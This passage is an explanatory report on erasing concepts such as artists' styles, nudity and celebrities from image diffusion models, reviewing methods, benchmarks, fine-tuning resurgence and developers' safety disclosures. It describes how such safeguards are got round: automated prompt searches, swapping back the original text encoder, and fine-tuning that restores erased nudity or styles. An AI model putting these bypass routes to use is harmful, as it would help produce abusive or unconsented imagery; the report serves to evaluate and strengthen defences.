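Here c_art stands for the numbers for "art". The first sum asks each erased name to have the effect that "art" used to have. The second asks each preserved name to keep its old effect. One formula gives the best answer:

W = (sum over erased names of W_old c_art cᵀ + sum over preserved names of W_old c cᵀ) × (sum over all names of c cᵀ)⁻¹

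cᵀ means c written as a row, so each product is a table, like W, and ⁻¹ means the inverse of a table.

In a simplified example, a text encoder turns each term into two numbers: Van Gogh is (1, 0), Monet is (0, 1) and "art" is (0.5, 0.5). The old weights pass these numbers on unchanged. If the developer erases Van Gogh and preserves Monet, the last bracket in the formula has no effect, and the new table has (0.5, 0.5) as its first column and (0, 1) as its second. Van Gogh's name now produces (0.5, 0.5), which is what "art" produced under the old weights, and Monet's still produces (0, 1).

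Edvard Munch is on neither list. If his numbers are (0.8, 0.2), close to Van Gogh's, his name now produces 0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 0.6). He has lost half of what he shared with Van Gogh, although nobody asked for that. The developer can add him to the preserved names, but no table of four numbers can then meet all three demands, so the formula finds a compromise:

| Name | Before | Munch not on a list | Munch preserved |
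|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.69, 0.31) |
| Monet | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.05, 0.95) |
| Munch | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.56, 0.44) |

Protecting Munch brings back part of Van Gogh and still doesn't fully protect Munch.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768 numbers per word, so it has far more room to separate names, but the room runs out. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest, and then tested the model on everyday scenes:

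| Artists erased | Difference from real pictures (lower is better) | Match with the prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

UCE works when it erases 100 artists, but erasing 500 leaves the model nearly useless, even for prompts unrelated to art. The researchers suggest that a model needs some minimum number of artists to draw well. They also cite a count of more than 1,800 artistic styles that diffusion models can imitate. UCE could therefore handle an opt-out used by a hundred artists, but not an opt-in rule that removes everyone who hasn't agreed.

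Researchers are still refining this approach. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the calculation so that many of the new weights end up at zero. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) look for a direct solution that distorts unrelated concepts less in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*.

### A hundred names, and prompts that fight back

A prompt can still evoke Van Gogh after a developer has suppressed his name, because the text encoder lets each word pick up information from the words before it. In "a Van Gogh painting of a wheat field", the numbers that represent "field" carry some trace of the painter. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers for "puppy" with those for the marker at the end of the prompt, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy from the remaining traces.

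Their method, MACE, erases up to 100 concepts in three stages:

1. A calculation much like UCE's changes how the network reads the surrounding words, so that they act as they would in a prompt with a general term in place of the unwanted name.
2. For each concept, the program trains a separate LoRA adapter on eight generated pictures. The adapter weakens the link between the name and the parts of the picture that show the concept.
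3. A second calculation merges all the adapters into the model, so that each name gets the response its own adapter would have given.

The adapters that hobbyists use to add a face can thus also remove one. MACE trains them mostly on the later steps of image generation. In the early steps, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is a vague outline that could become anyone, so interfering then could also damage portraits of other celebrities named Paul.

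*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses users who search for prompts that get around an erasure. Its method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between finding a prompt that makes the edited model behave like the original and extending the erasure to that prompt.

A simple version of this, built on ESD to erase nudity, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 73% to 43%. It also made ordinary pictures much worse, and their measured difference from real pictures rose from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a set of harmless prompts and penalised the model whenever its response to them changed.

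They also found that training the text encoder worked better than training the denoising network. One edited encoder can then protect several models, which is convenient for a company that runs them on its own computers. But if the weights are open, a user could undo the protection by putting back the original CLIP encoder, which is public.

### Scoring an erasure

The MACE paper sets out three requirements for erasing a concept. The model should stop drawing the concept when a prompt names it, stop when a prompt uses a synonym, and still draw everything else as before. Researchers usually test these by generating pictures and counting, with a classifier, how many show the erased concept and how many show the concepts that should remain. They measure image quality separately.

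Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, applied such tests to 206 concepts, including 40 art styles. They asked for each style by name and with descriptions that left the name out, and checked both randomly chosen and similar styles. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier found the style in question:

| Model | Erased style, by name | Erased style, from a long description | Random other styles | Similar styles |
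|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 67.8% | 10.9% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| Concept ablation | 13.6% | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| ESD | 1.7% | 4.5% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| UCE | 4.7% | 6.0% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| MACE | 3.6% | 6.9% | 62.4% | 58.1% |

All four methods stop Van Gogh's name from producing his style, but three of them also badly damage the model's ability to produce similar styles. ESD reduces the model's success with those styles by about 70%, much more than Gandikota and colleagues' own study suggested. UCE reduces it by more than half, though a developer might do better by carefully choosing which names to preserve. MACE reduces it by only about 15%.

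Descriptions rarely reproduced a style even in the unedited model, so erasure explains little of the low figures in that column. Everyday objects are a better test because the unedited model can draw them from a description. After MACE erased an object, the model drew it in 1.4% of pictures when the prompt named it, but in 29.5% when a long description replaced the name.

Faces caused fewer problems. UCE reduced recognisable pictures of the erased celebrities from about 90% to 0.3%, and the model drew similar celebrities almost as well as before (81.4% against 82.2%). With erasure, the developer also doesn't need to find everyone's pictures, at least for people the model can draw from their names.

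The quality scores are harder to interpret because Wei and colleagues compared the generated images with everyday photographs. Every model edited to remove art styles scored better than the original, but this may be because its images looked less like paintings and more like photographs. ESD strengthened the model's existing bias toward men in all five groups of concepts, while the other methods gave mixed results.

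Erasing a concept can leave some examples of it intact and affect related concepts. According to *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), a model with "car" erased still drew a red car, and erasing "red car" affected red buses.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, attribute such damage to concepts that share directions inside the model, as Van Gogh and Munch do in the two-number example. Their method identifies the harmless features that overlap most with the unwanted one and removes only the part of the unwanted direction that doesn't affect them. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the number of exposed body parts a detector found from 646 to 5, compared with 121 for ESD and 186 for UCE. The match between ordinary prompts and pictures hardly changed. But the correction runs while the model generates a picture, so someone with the weights could presumably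 leave it out.

### Newer models

Developers of erasure methods have mostly tested them on the older Stable Diffusion design. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods are poorly suited to newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Training-based methods need a lot of computation on a model as large as FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, and they often depend on how the older models were trained. Methods that calculate the changes to a model directly need little computation, but their errors build up when a developer erases one concept after another.

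The researchers' alternative, BLOCK, replaces a narrow layer that carries information from the text encoder to the rest of the model. The new layer does the same job using many separate features, only 32 of which are active at a time. To erase Van Gogh, the program finds the features his name activates and redirects them to produce what an empty prompt would. Preparing the new layer for FLUX.1-dev took about an hour and a half, and each erasure then took about a second.

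Kumar and colleagues tested ten styles, including Van Gogh's. They report the share of pictures that did not show the erased style, which makes UCE's score of 67% on FLUX.1-dev look respectable. But the unedited model produced a recognisable style only about a third of the time. Turning the scores round shows how much each method changed:

| Pictures showing the requested style | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
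|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.1% | 31.8% |
| After erasure with UCE | 38.2% | 32.6% |
| After erasure with BLOCK | 30.4% | 11.4% |

UCE apparently achieved nothing on FLUX.1-dev. BLOCK cut the number of recognisable pictures by about two thirds on that model and by about half on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The older methods achieve much larger reductions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the two studies used different styles and classifiers.

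The classifier supplied with the benchmark Kumar and colleagues used would have hidden this. It had been trained on pictures by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recognised the right style in only 2% of the pictures FLUX.1-dev made before any erasure, so it would have counted the style as erased in the other 98%. Kumar and colleagues switched to a general vision model, which agreed with two human raters on 84 of the 89 pictures in which both raters had recognised the intended style.

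BLOCK also worked less well on styles that weren't used to prepare it. When the researchers prepared the layer with five of the ten styles, erasure succeeded in 71% of pictures for those five and 53% for the others. A little-known illustrator might therefore get less protection than Van Gogh.

### Removing the knowledge or blocking the route

A model that no longer imitates Van Gogh's style on request may have lost the ability to produce it, or may still have that ability but no longer respond to his name. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. They compared erasure methods on ten kinds of object and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol.

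Researchers have repeatedly gotten models to draw an erased concept without retraining them. The table shows how often a classifier found the concept when the prompt named it, and how often it did after an automated search for another input that would produce it. It also shows how often the model still drew unrelated concepts correctly.

| Method | Concept found, by name | Concept found, after search | Unrelated concepts correct |
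|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at predicting pictures of the concept. Kumari and colleagues rejected a similar approach because it harmed related concepts. The task-vector method first fine-tunes the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

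All five methods appear successful when tested only with prompts that name Van Gogh. The search reveals differences between them that fit how each one works. UCE and the first version of ESD change only how the model processes the prompt, so most of what it learned about painting wheat fields and night skies should remain. Methods that change more of the network leave less for the search to find, but they also damage more of what the developer wanted to keep.

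Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the images that replaced the erased concept. As they strengthened gradient ascent or the task vectors, the concept tended to turn into one particular neighbouring concept, as if generation were still guided towards the original but missed it. With ESD the replacements were more varied, like images generated without a prompt.

The division isn't clean, though. The task-vector model resisted the search well, but when the researchers gave it Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with part of the picture missing, it filled the gap recognisably. So no single test can establish that the knowledge has gone. Gradient ascent did well on most of the tests, but the resulting model gets nearly half of all unrelated requests wrong, so a developer would probably not want to publish it.

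Blocking the route from prompt to image may still be enough for some purposes. It suits the Open Model Initiative's exclusion of artists, which covered only their names, but not its exclusion of unconsented likenesses, which covered the images themselves.

Removing the knowledge raises a harder question about where an artist's style ends. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Munch, who painted later in a related style, and conclude that current methods can't give a developer that much control. A painter can reasonably ask a developer to disconnect her name, but removing everything that resembles her work also removes some of what the model knows about other painters, who may not have asked for that.

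## Whether erased concepts stay erased under fine-tuning

Most methods for erasing an artist such as Van Gogh from a model leave much of what it learned about him in place, so further training may be able to reconnect his name to it. This matters for open models because many people fine-tune them or load adapters instead of using them as released. Erasure persistence is how far an erased concept stays suppressed after these changes.

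Fine-tuning can restore an erased concept deliberately, when someone trains the model on pictures of it, or accidentally, when someone trains the model on something else, such as photographs of their dog. Enough training on enough pictures will teach a model almost anything, so a developer can only hope to make deliberate restoration harder. Keeping a concept erased through a small amount of unrelated fine-tuning is a much less demanding requirement.

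### Restoring Van Gogh on purpose

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods and then tried to restore it. They froze each erased model and trained a new adapter on pictures that the original model had made in his style. They had 2,000 of these pictures, but each adapter saw at most 100 because training lasted 100 steps with one picture per step.

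The fine-tuning was enough to restore the style in most of the models. Afterwards, the erasure methods ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune suppressed it in only 1.5% to 18.5% of pictures. CeFlune, the researchers' own method, had suppressed it in 99% of pictures before fine-tuning, but did so in only 6.5% after 50 steps and in none after 100. AdvUnlearn did far better, with its suppression rate falling from 92% to 72.5%.

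Some of the models had suppressed the style less than others even before fine-tuning. On the same prompts, UCE had suppressed it in only 43.5% of pictures. The classifier also counted a picture as a Van Gogh if his name was among its top ten predictions, so a faint resemblance may have been enough.

The researchers don't explain why AdvUnlearn held up. One possible reason is that it alters the text encoder, while the new adapters went into the denoising network. If the altered encoder produces much the same numbers for "Van Gogh" as for other words, an adapter can't easily link the style to his name. Even if this guess is right, AdvUnlearn would do little to protect an open model, because users can swap the original encoder back in.

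Ren and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps to teach a single artist's style to Blank Canvas, a model trained on almost no art. The experimental settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap in training steps is consistent with an erased model still holding most of the style. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also recovered erased concepts on FLUX.1-dev, so the weakness is not confined to older models.

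Li, Liu and colleagues point out that quick restoration may be useful if the reason for erasing a concept changes. For example, an artist who asked a developer to erase her style might later license it.

### When other pictures bring a concept back

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, gave the accidental kind of return its name, concept resurgence. (Suriyakumar later worked on Gaussian probing, the test for abusive adapters.) They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate test, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned the model on other objects. They tried seven erasure methods. The table shows how often the erased person or object appeared on request for four of them:

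| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's erasures but hardly affected UCE's. UCE maps a name directly to a broader term such as "a person", which the researchers suspect makes its erasures more resistant to fine-tuning. UCE worked much less well on violence, self-harm and other unsafe content, which still appeared in 65% of the test pictures before any fine-tuning.

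The fine-tuning pictures were unrelated only in that they left out the erased people and objects. A model trained on hundreds of famous faces may well get better at famous faces in general. Still, after MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 training steps restored some of the model's ability to depict them. Erased objects also sometimes appeared in response to other prompts, as when a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car.

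Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion with ESD, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of Pokémon, which are further from the erased concept. The share of unsafe pictures it generated rose from 3.9% to 20.0% when both the erasure and the fine-tuning used adapters, and from 9.2% to 13.6% when both changed all the weights. When the erasure changed all the weights and the fine-tuning used an adapter, the share fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.9%.

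During fine-tuning, nudity came back before the model had learned the Pokémon style. Kim and colleagues think fine-tuning first moves the weights back towards their original state and only then learns the new material. To test this, they subtracted the Pokémon adapter's weights from the original model, which reduced nudity somewhat. The adapter had apparently learned to reverse the erasure as well as to produce the Pokémon style.

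Something similar happened in FLUX.1, from which the researchers had erased nothing. Before fine-tuning, 3% of its pictures contained an artist's signature, even though the prompts asked for one. After fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures without signatures, 25% did. The developer has not disclosed what it did to make the model safer, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning undid a deliberate safeguard.

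The most thorough test so far used just four pictures of a dog. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then taught each model the dog. The table shows how often prompts for the erased concept still produced it before and after 200 steps of DreamBooth training:

| Method | Gun | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
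| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% → 30% | 52% → 83% | 32% → 40% |
| SPM | 22% → 24% | 44% → 58% | 42% → 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 12% → 14% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

(The last two are defences designed to survive fine-tuning. SHACE is the researchers' own.)

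The smallest changes mean little. The figures for guns and Van Gogh are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so a two-point rise is probably a single picture. The larger changes show that fine-tuning on pictures of a dog can weaken the erasure. UCE held up well on celebrities, but its failures on nudity nearly doubled. Automated searches for prompts that get round the erasure found more damage. They recovered nudity from the Co-Erasing model 12% of the time before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards.

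Fine-tuning on four dog pictures undid far less of ESD's erasure than fine-tuning on a collection of celebrities or objects had in 2024. The training sets differed in both size and resemblance to the erased concept, so the two studies can't show which mattered more. Kim and colleagues report that closer resemblance made the effect stronger, and that fine-tuning on larger sets of Pokémon pictures led to more unsafe pictures over time.

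Resurgence complicates the Open Model Initiative's rule that people are responsible for what they add. Someone who fine-tunes a model on pictures of her dog has added only the dog, and she could not tell from the pictures that the model might now produce nudity too. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer has to erase a concept permanently or whether responsibility passes to a user who restores it by accident, and they leave the question open. The developer is at least better placed to detect the problem, because it can fine-tune its own model on a few harmless subjects before release and check whether erased concepts return. Most hobbyists could not be expected to run such a test.

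### Why a golf ball returned before Van Gogh

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (April 2026), Aladawi, Alam and Karray compared how quickly an erased object and an erased style come back. They erased golf balls or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model in ten stages on pictures of other things, starting with those closest in meaning to the erased concept. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier found it in at least 30% of the model's pictures and those pictures matched the prompt nearly as well as the original model's.

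With the version of ESD that changes layers outside cross-attention, the golf ball returned after training on 50 pictures. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth checkpoint, after roughly 300. The researchers think styles take longer because they consist of patterns spread across many parts of the network, and training has to shift many of these together. They think an object is more concentrated, so fewer weights have to change.

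The explanation is plausible, and it fits the dog experiment, where ESD's erasure of guns weakened more than its erasure of Van Gogh. But it rests on one object and one style, and the researchers inferred it from the timing without measuring where either concept is located. The training pictures also differed between the two tests, and pictures of other balls may simply have more in common with a golf ball than other painters' work has with Van Gogh's.

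The choice of layers also mattered. When ESD changed only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style never came back and the golf ball returned at the fourth checkpoint. This version leaves more of the style in the model, where a search for the right input can find it, but training on pictures that don't mention Van Gogh does little to restore the model's response to his name. Shallow erasure can therefore be easy to bypass deliberately but still fairly unlikely to be undone by accident. But cross-attention edits with ESD failed badly when Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on other celebrities.

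Suriyakumar and colleagues also worked out why resurgence happens in a simplified model whose predictions are a plain matrix multiplication. Suppose erasure has set the model's response in one direction to zero. If the new pictures push the weights in a direction that overlaps with it at all, some of the response has to come back:

change in the erased direction ≥ 2 × √(1 − a) × overlap / (a × v + 1 − a)

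Here a sets how much of the picture survives the noise, as in the training loop for diffusion models. The overlap runs from 0 to 1, and v measures how much the new pictures vary in the erased direction. With a = 0.9 and an overlap of only 0.1, the change is at least 0.06 if v is 1, and at least 0.33, about five times as much, if v is 0.1. When the new pictures vary little in the erased direction, they constrain the weights only weakly there, so a slight push changes the weights a lot.

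Real networks are not linear, and the researchers don't know how far the result applies to them. It still suggests that a developer can't rely on users training on unrelated things to prevent resurgence, because two kinds of picture usually have something in common.

### Defences and what they have withstood

ResAlign, a method from 2025, prepares for fine-tuning in advance. While erasing a concept, it estimates what the model would become if someone fine-tuned it, and adjusts the weights so that this later model would not produce the concept either. Simulating whole training runs would take too much computation, so it approximates the result:

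fine-tuned weights = the weights that minimise (error on the new pictures + strength × distance² from the erased weights)

The second term keeps the solution close to the starting point, as fine-tuning usually does. ResAlign repeats this process for several kinds of fine-tuning to prepare the model for more than one.

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested ResAlign by teaching a model a new subject, a dog, with three common methods: DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, which changes only a few of the weights. Guns appeared in 4% of pictures before fine-tuning and in 4% to 8% afterwards. The figure rose to 10% when the new subject was a person and 12% when it was a vase. With two less common methods, BOFT and LoHa, it reached 14% and 12%. ResAlign therefore gave real protection, but somewhat less in new conditions, though these results come from the makers of a competing method.

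The researchers' own defence, SHACE, erases a concept by changing only some of the model's attention heads, small units in each attention layer that process the same information in parallel. To choose which heads to change, they fine-tuned the original model on a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower, and ranked the heads by how little their output changed in direction and strength. They then froze the 30 most stable heads and erased the concept using the others. They reason that fine-tuning tends to return stable heads to their original behaviour, so any erasure stored there would not last.

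SHACE held up in all the tests that ResAlign went through. Guns appeared in no more than 6% of pictures after any of the five fine-tuning methods, and in 8% after DreamBooth training three times as long. But the researchers' control experiment casts doubt on their explanation, because freezing almost any 30 heads kept guns rare on ordinary prompts. With no heads frozen, the share of pictures containing guns rose from 0% to 34%. It rose from 2% to 4% with 30 randomly chosen heads frozen, and from 0% to 4% with the 30 least stable heads frozen.

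The stable heads did better against automated prompt searches, which found guns 16% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 42% for random heads. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the figures were 10% and 34%. Choosing stable heads seems to have made the initial erasure more thorough but had much less effect on how well it lasted.

Aladawi and colleagues add about six minutes of training to a model that has already had a concept erased. They first run the model on things that look like the erased concept and find the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary. For a golf ball, the lookalikes include pearls, eggs and table-tennis balls. They then train the model for 100 more steps, removing the part of every weight change that lies along those directions. If a proposed change is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the method keeps only (0, 4).

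The method removes those parts of the changes only during the developer's own 100 steps. Someone who fine-tunes the model later uses ordinary training, which can still move the weights in the reserved directions. The paper's claim that the method guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure is therefore too strong.

The results are also more modest. The researchers tested the method against their ten-stage training on other concepts. It delayed the golf ball's return from the first checkpoint to the fourth when the concept had been erased with the deeper version of ESD, but made no difference with the cross-attention version. For Van Gogh, the classifier's highest score fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, which the researchers counted as complete protection because it was below their 30% threshold. The method's strength also needed careful tuning, since Van Gogh returned at the eighth checkpoint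 when it was set too low or too high.

Reserving the directions of objects that look like a golf ball delayed the golf ball's return to the fourth checkpoint, while reserving those of tennis balls, footballs and basketballs delayed it only to the second. Visual similarity apparently matters more than whether people would put two things in the same category, a finding that may help other defences.

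Kim and colleagues propose a simpler method called Modular LoRA. The developer stores the erasure in an adapter, removes the adapter before fine-tuning the model, and reattaches it afterwards. Fine-tuning can't undo the erasure because the adapter isn't attached at the time. This suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers on its own computers. With open weights, it works only if users reattach the adapter, and they can choose not to.

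None of these tests trained the model on the erased concept itself. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other methods of changing a model's weights offer a general guarantee that a concept will stay erased after such training. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method to slow deliberate relearning. Its theory assumes plain gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, but most people train with Adam, which scales the adjustment separately for every weight. When the researchers switched to Adam on Stable Diffusion, their protected models relearned erased concepts about as easily as models from existing methods.

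### Why filtering has lasted longer in language models

Erasure is no more durable in language models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of fine-tuning steps have repeatedly undone attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model. The best defences withstand several hundred steps in outside tests, although their developers often report thousands.

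Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training a language model. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The model knew much less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it the subject. It could still answer questions by using a relevant textbook or paper included in the prompt.

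Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering a language model's training data creates lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language.

Image models trained on filtered data are the fair comparison for language models trained the same way. These image models learned to draw children or imitate a painter after brief fine-tuning on small sets of pictures. Training steps in language and image models are not equivalent, so the results don't show exactly how much more training one needs than the other, but image models seem to need much less to learn what was filtered out.

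No experiment has tested why, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely explanation is that a visual concept is mostly a new arrangement of things the model can already draw, and a few pictures show nearly all of what is new. A technical field contains thousands of separate facts, and learning one often helps little with learning the next. In this respect, a single style or character is more like the narrow topics on which text filters also fail.

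A partly retrained image model may also be useful to someone when a partly retrained language model is not. A portrait with the wrong ear can still be a recognisable likeness, whereas a technical procedure may fail because of one wrong step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets a whole ten-step procedure right only 35% of the time.

The difficulty of obtaining and understanding the training material probably matters too. Anyone can find twenty pictures by a popular illustrator, but collecting and understanding the literature of a specialised field takes time and expertise. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is in practice. They also point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a model that resists that much fine-tuning may be cheap to retrain.

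Removing whole visual fields from an image model's training data instead of single concepts, as *Deep Ignorance* did with text, probably would not prevent imitation of a single artist. Blank Canvas is close to that experiment. Its makers removed nearly all art, and the model still learned one style at a time with little trouble. Restoring everything the filter removed, with thousands of artists and many kinds of art, would presumably take far more pictures and training, but a person who wants to imitate one illustrator doesn't need to do that.

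## Open image and video models since 2025, and the dispute over developers' responsibility

A fairly small amount of fine-tuning undoes both filtering and erasure, but developers of open-weight models have little else to rely on once they publish the weights. Some developers use both methods and describe what they did, while others release equally capable models and disclose almost nothing. People disagree about whether a developer who does little shares responsibility for what others make with the model.

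### What Black Forest Labs leaves out of FLUX

Black Forest Labs, whose founders include several of Stable Diffusion's creators, discloses more than most developers. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card for a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from November 2025, reports that before training, the company removed several categories of sexual images, along with known CSAM identified with the Internet Watch Foundation's help. After training, the company fine-tuned the model several times to prevent it from producing CSAM or sexual images of real people without their consent, whether from a prompt or an uploaded photograph.

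The card does not mention removing ordinary pictures of children. Black Forest Labs seems to have made the same choice as Stability AI in 2022, to keep pictures of children and filter out nudity.

It also does not mention removing artists' names. The company advertises that FLUX.2 can copy a style or a character from reference pictures without any fine-tuning, so removing the names would protect artists very little. Filtering the training data can't stop such a model from producing an unconsented likeness either, because the user can supply the face in a reference picture.

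Black Forest Labs restricts what people do with a likeness. Its *Usage Policy*, revised in August 2026, requires "verified, documented, and informed consent" for realistic depictions of a real person that are sexual, degrading or misleading. It does not require this consent for harmless portraits, which the Open Model Initiative would have excluded along with the harmful depictions.

To test the suppression, Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside firm, to attack its five FLUX.2 models and several rivals with about 3,800 prompts, some accompanied by pictures. The attacks included attempts to assemble an abusive picture from harmless parts, and people classified the results. The company reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that its models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, whose Hunyuan Image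 3.0 did worst.

The company published these failure rates only as a proportion of Hunyuan's, so the absolute risk is unknown. If a rival model failed on 30% of attempts and a FLUX model on 3%, someone would need 9 tries with the rival and 99 with FLUX for a 95% chance of at least one failure, by the formula that Creţu and colleagues use. At four seconds a picture, 99 tries would take less than seven minutes. A tenfold improvement would spare many people unwanted results and discourage some casual misuse, but it wouldn't stop someone willing to keep trying.

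Most of the models' resistance to misuse apparently came from the fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs found that it removed between 77% and 98% of the failures in earlier versions of the models, which had presumably all been trained on filtered data. A 90% reduction means a tenth as many failures, so some of these models may have been about as easy to misuse as their rivals before the fine-tuning. If later fine-tuning completely reversed this reduction, failures would become between 4 and 50 times as common.

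That is a real possibility, because training on unrelated pictures has weakened similar suppression in older models. Cinder's tests could not measure how FLUX.2 responds to fine-tuning or adapters. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than other developers'. This may be true, but the company gives no supporting measurements.

Black Forest Labs has disclosed less about the training data for FLUX 3, released in July 2026. In the public summary required by European rules, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the company reports using more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, which it obtained from other parties rather than by crawling the web itself. It describes the removal of illegal content in one general sentence and refers readers to its *Responsible AI Development Policy*, which dates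 from April 2025 and is not specific to any model. An outsider can't tell from either document what the filters removed or how much they missed.

In October 2026 Black Forest Labs released a small open-weight member of this family. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) says the model has 5.6 billion parameters, accepts up to ten reference pictures and can run on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. It comes with a base version for fine-tuning, and the company advertises that its size makes it cheaper to adapt. Most users want that, but it also makes it cheaper to retrain the model on whatever the developer left out.

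Companies can license the weights of Black Forest Labs' newest model and fine-tune them on their own material with help from its engineers, according to *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). Because Black Forest Labs knows who these customers are and helps them adapt the model, it can at least ask what the adaptation is for.

### Stability AI and two Chinese developers

Stability AI describes similar methods in less detail. Its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, says that the company filters its training data with classifiers for sexual content. The company also compared a subset of the data with lists of known CSAM and found no matches, but it doesn't give the size of the subset, so it's unclear how much of the data was checked. To suppress harmful abilities in finished models, it uses fine-tuning and adapters called "safety LoRAs".

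Stability AI says it tests all its models for CSAM by asking them for sexual images of adults, which it can do lawfully, and that it has found no problems related to CSAM. A model that can't draw nude adults probably can't draw nude children, at least until someone fine-tunes it. A British police unit tested Stable Diffusion 3 directly before its release and could not get it to produce CSAM.

Stability AI has not yet kept all its promises for open models. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, it promised to mark every image and video from its models as AI-generated by default. A year later it was marking output from its hosted service but not from its openly released models. It also promised to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data. It has not said in its transparency report whether it has done so, though removing the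 sexual content would have much the same effect.

The Chinese developers Alibaba and Tencent, whose video models are among the most popular open-weight ones, disclose much less. For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the December 2025 study that also compared versions of Stable Diffusion, Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports of ten open-weight video models for mentions of safeguards. Alibaba wrote that it had scored all of Wan 2.1's training data for sexual content and filtered it, but gave no further details. The researchers found nothing about filtering, suppression or testing in Tencent's report on HunyuanVideo.

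| Models | Filtered before training | Suppressed afterwards | Tests for abuse | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Sexual images, known CSAM | CSAM and sexual deepfakes | By an outside firm, without fine-tuning | Cut-offs, absolute failure rates |
| Stability AI's models, to April 2025 | Sexual images; a subset checked for known CSAM | Harmful concepts found in testing | By staff and outside experts | Size of the subset, cut-offs |
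| Wan 2.x | Material scored as sexual | No mention | No mention | Cut-off, amount removed |
| HunyuanVideo | No mention | No mention | No mention | Whether it has any exclusions |

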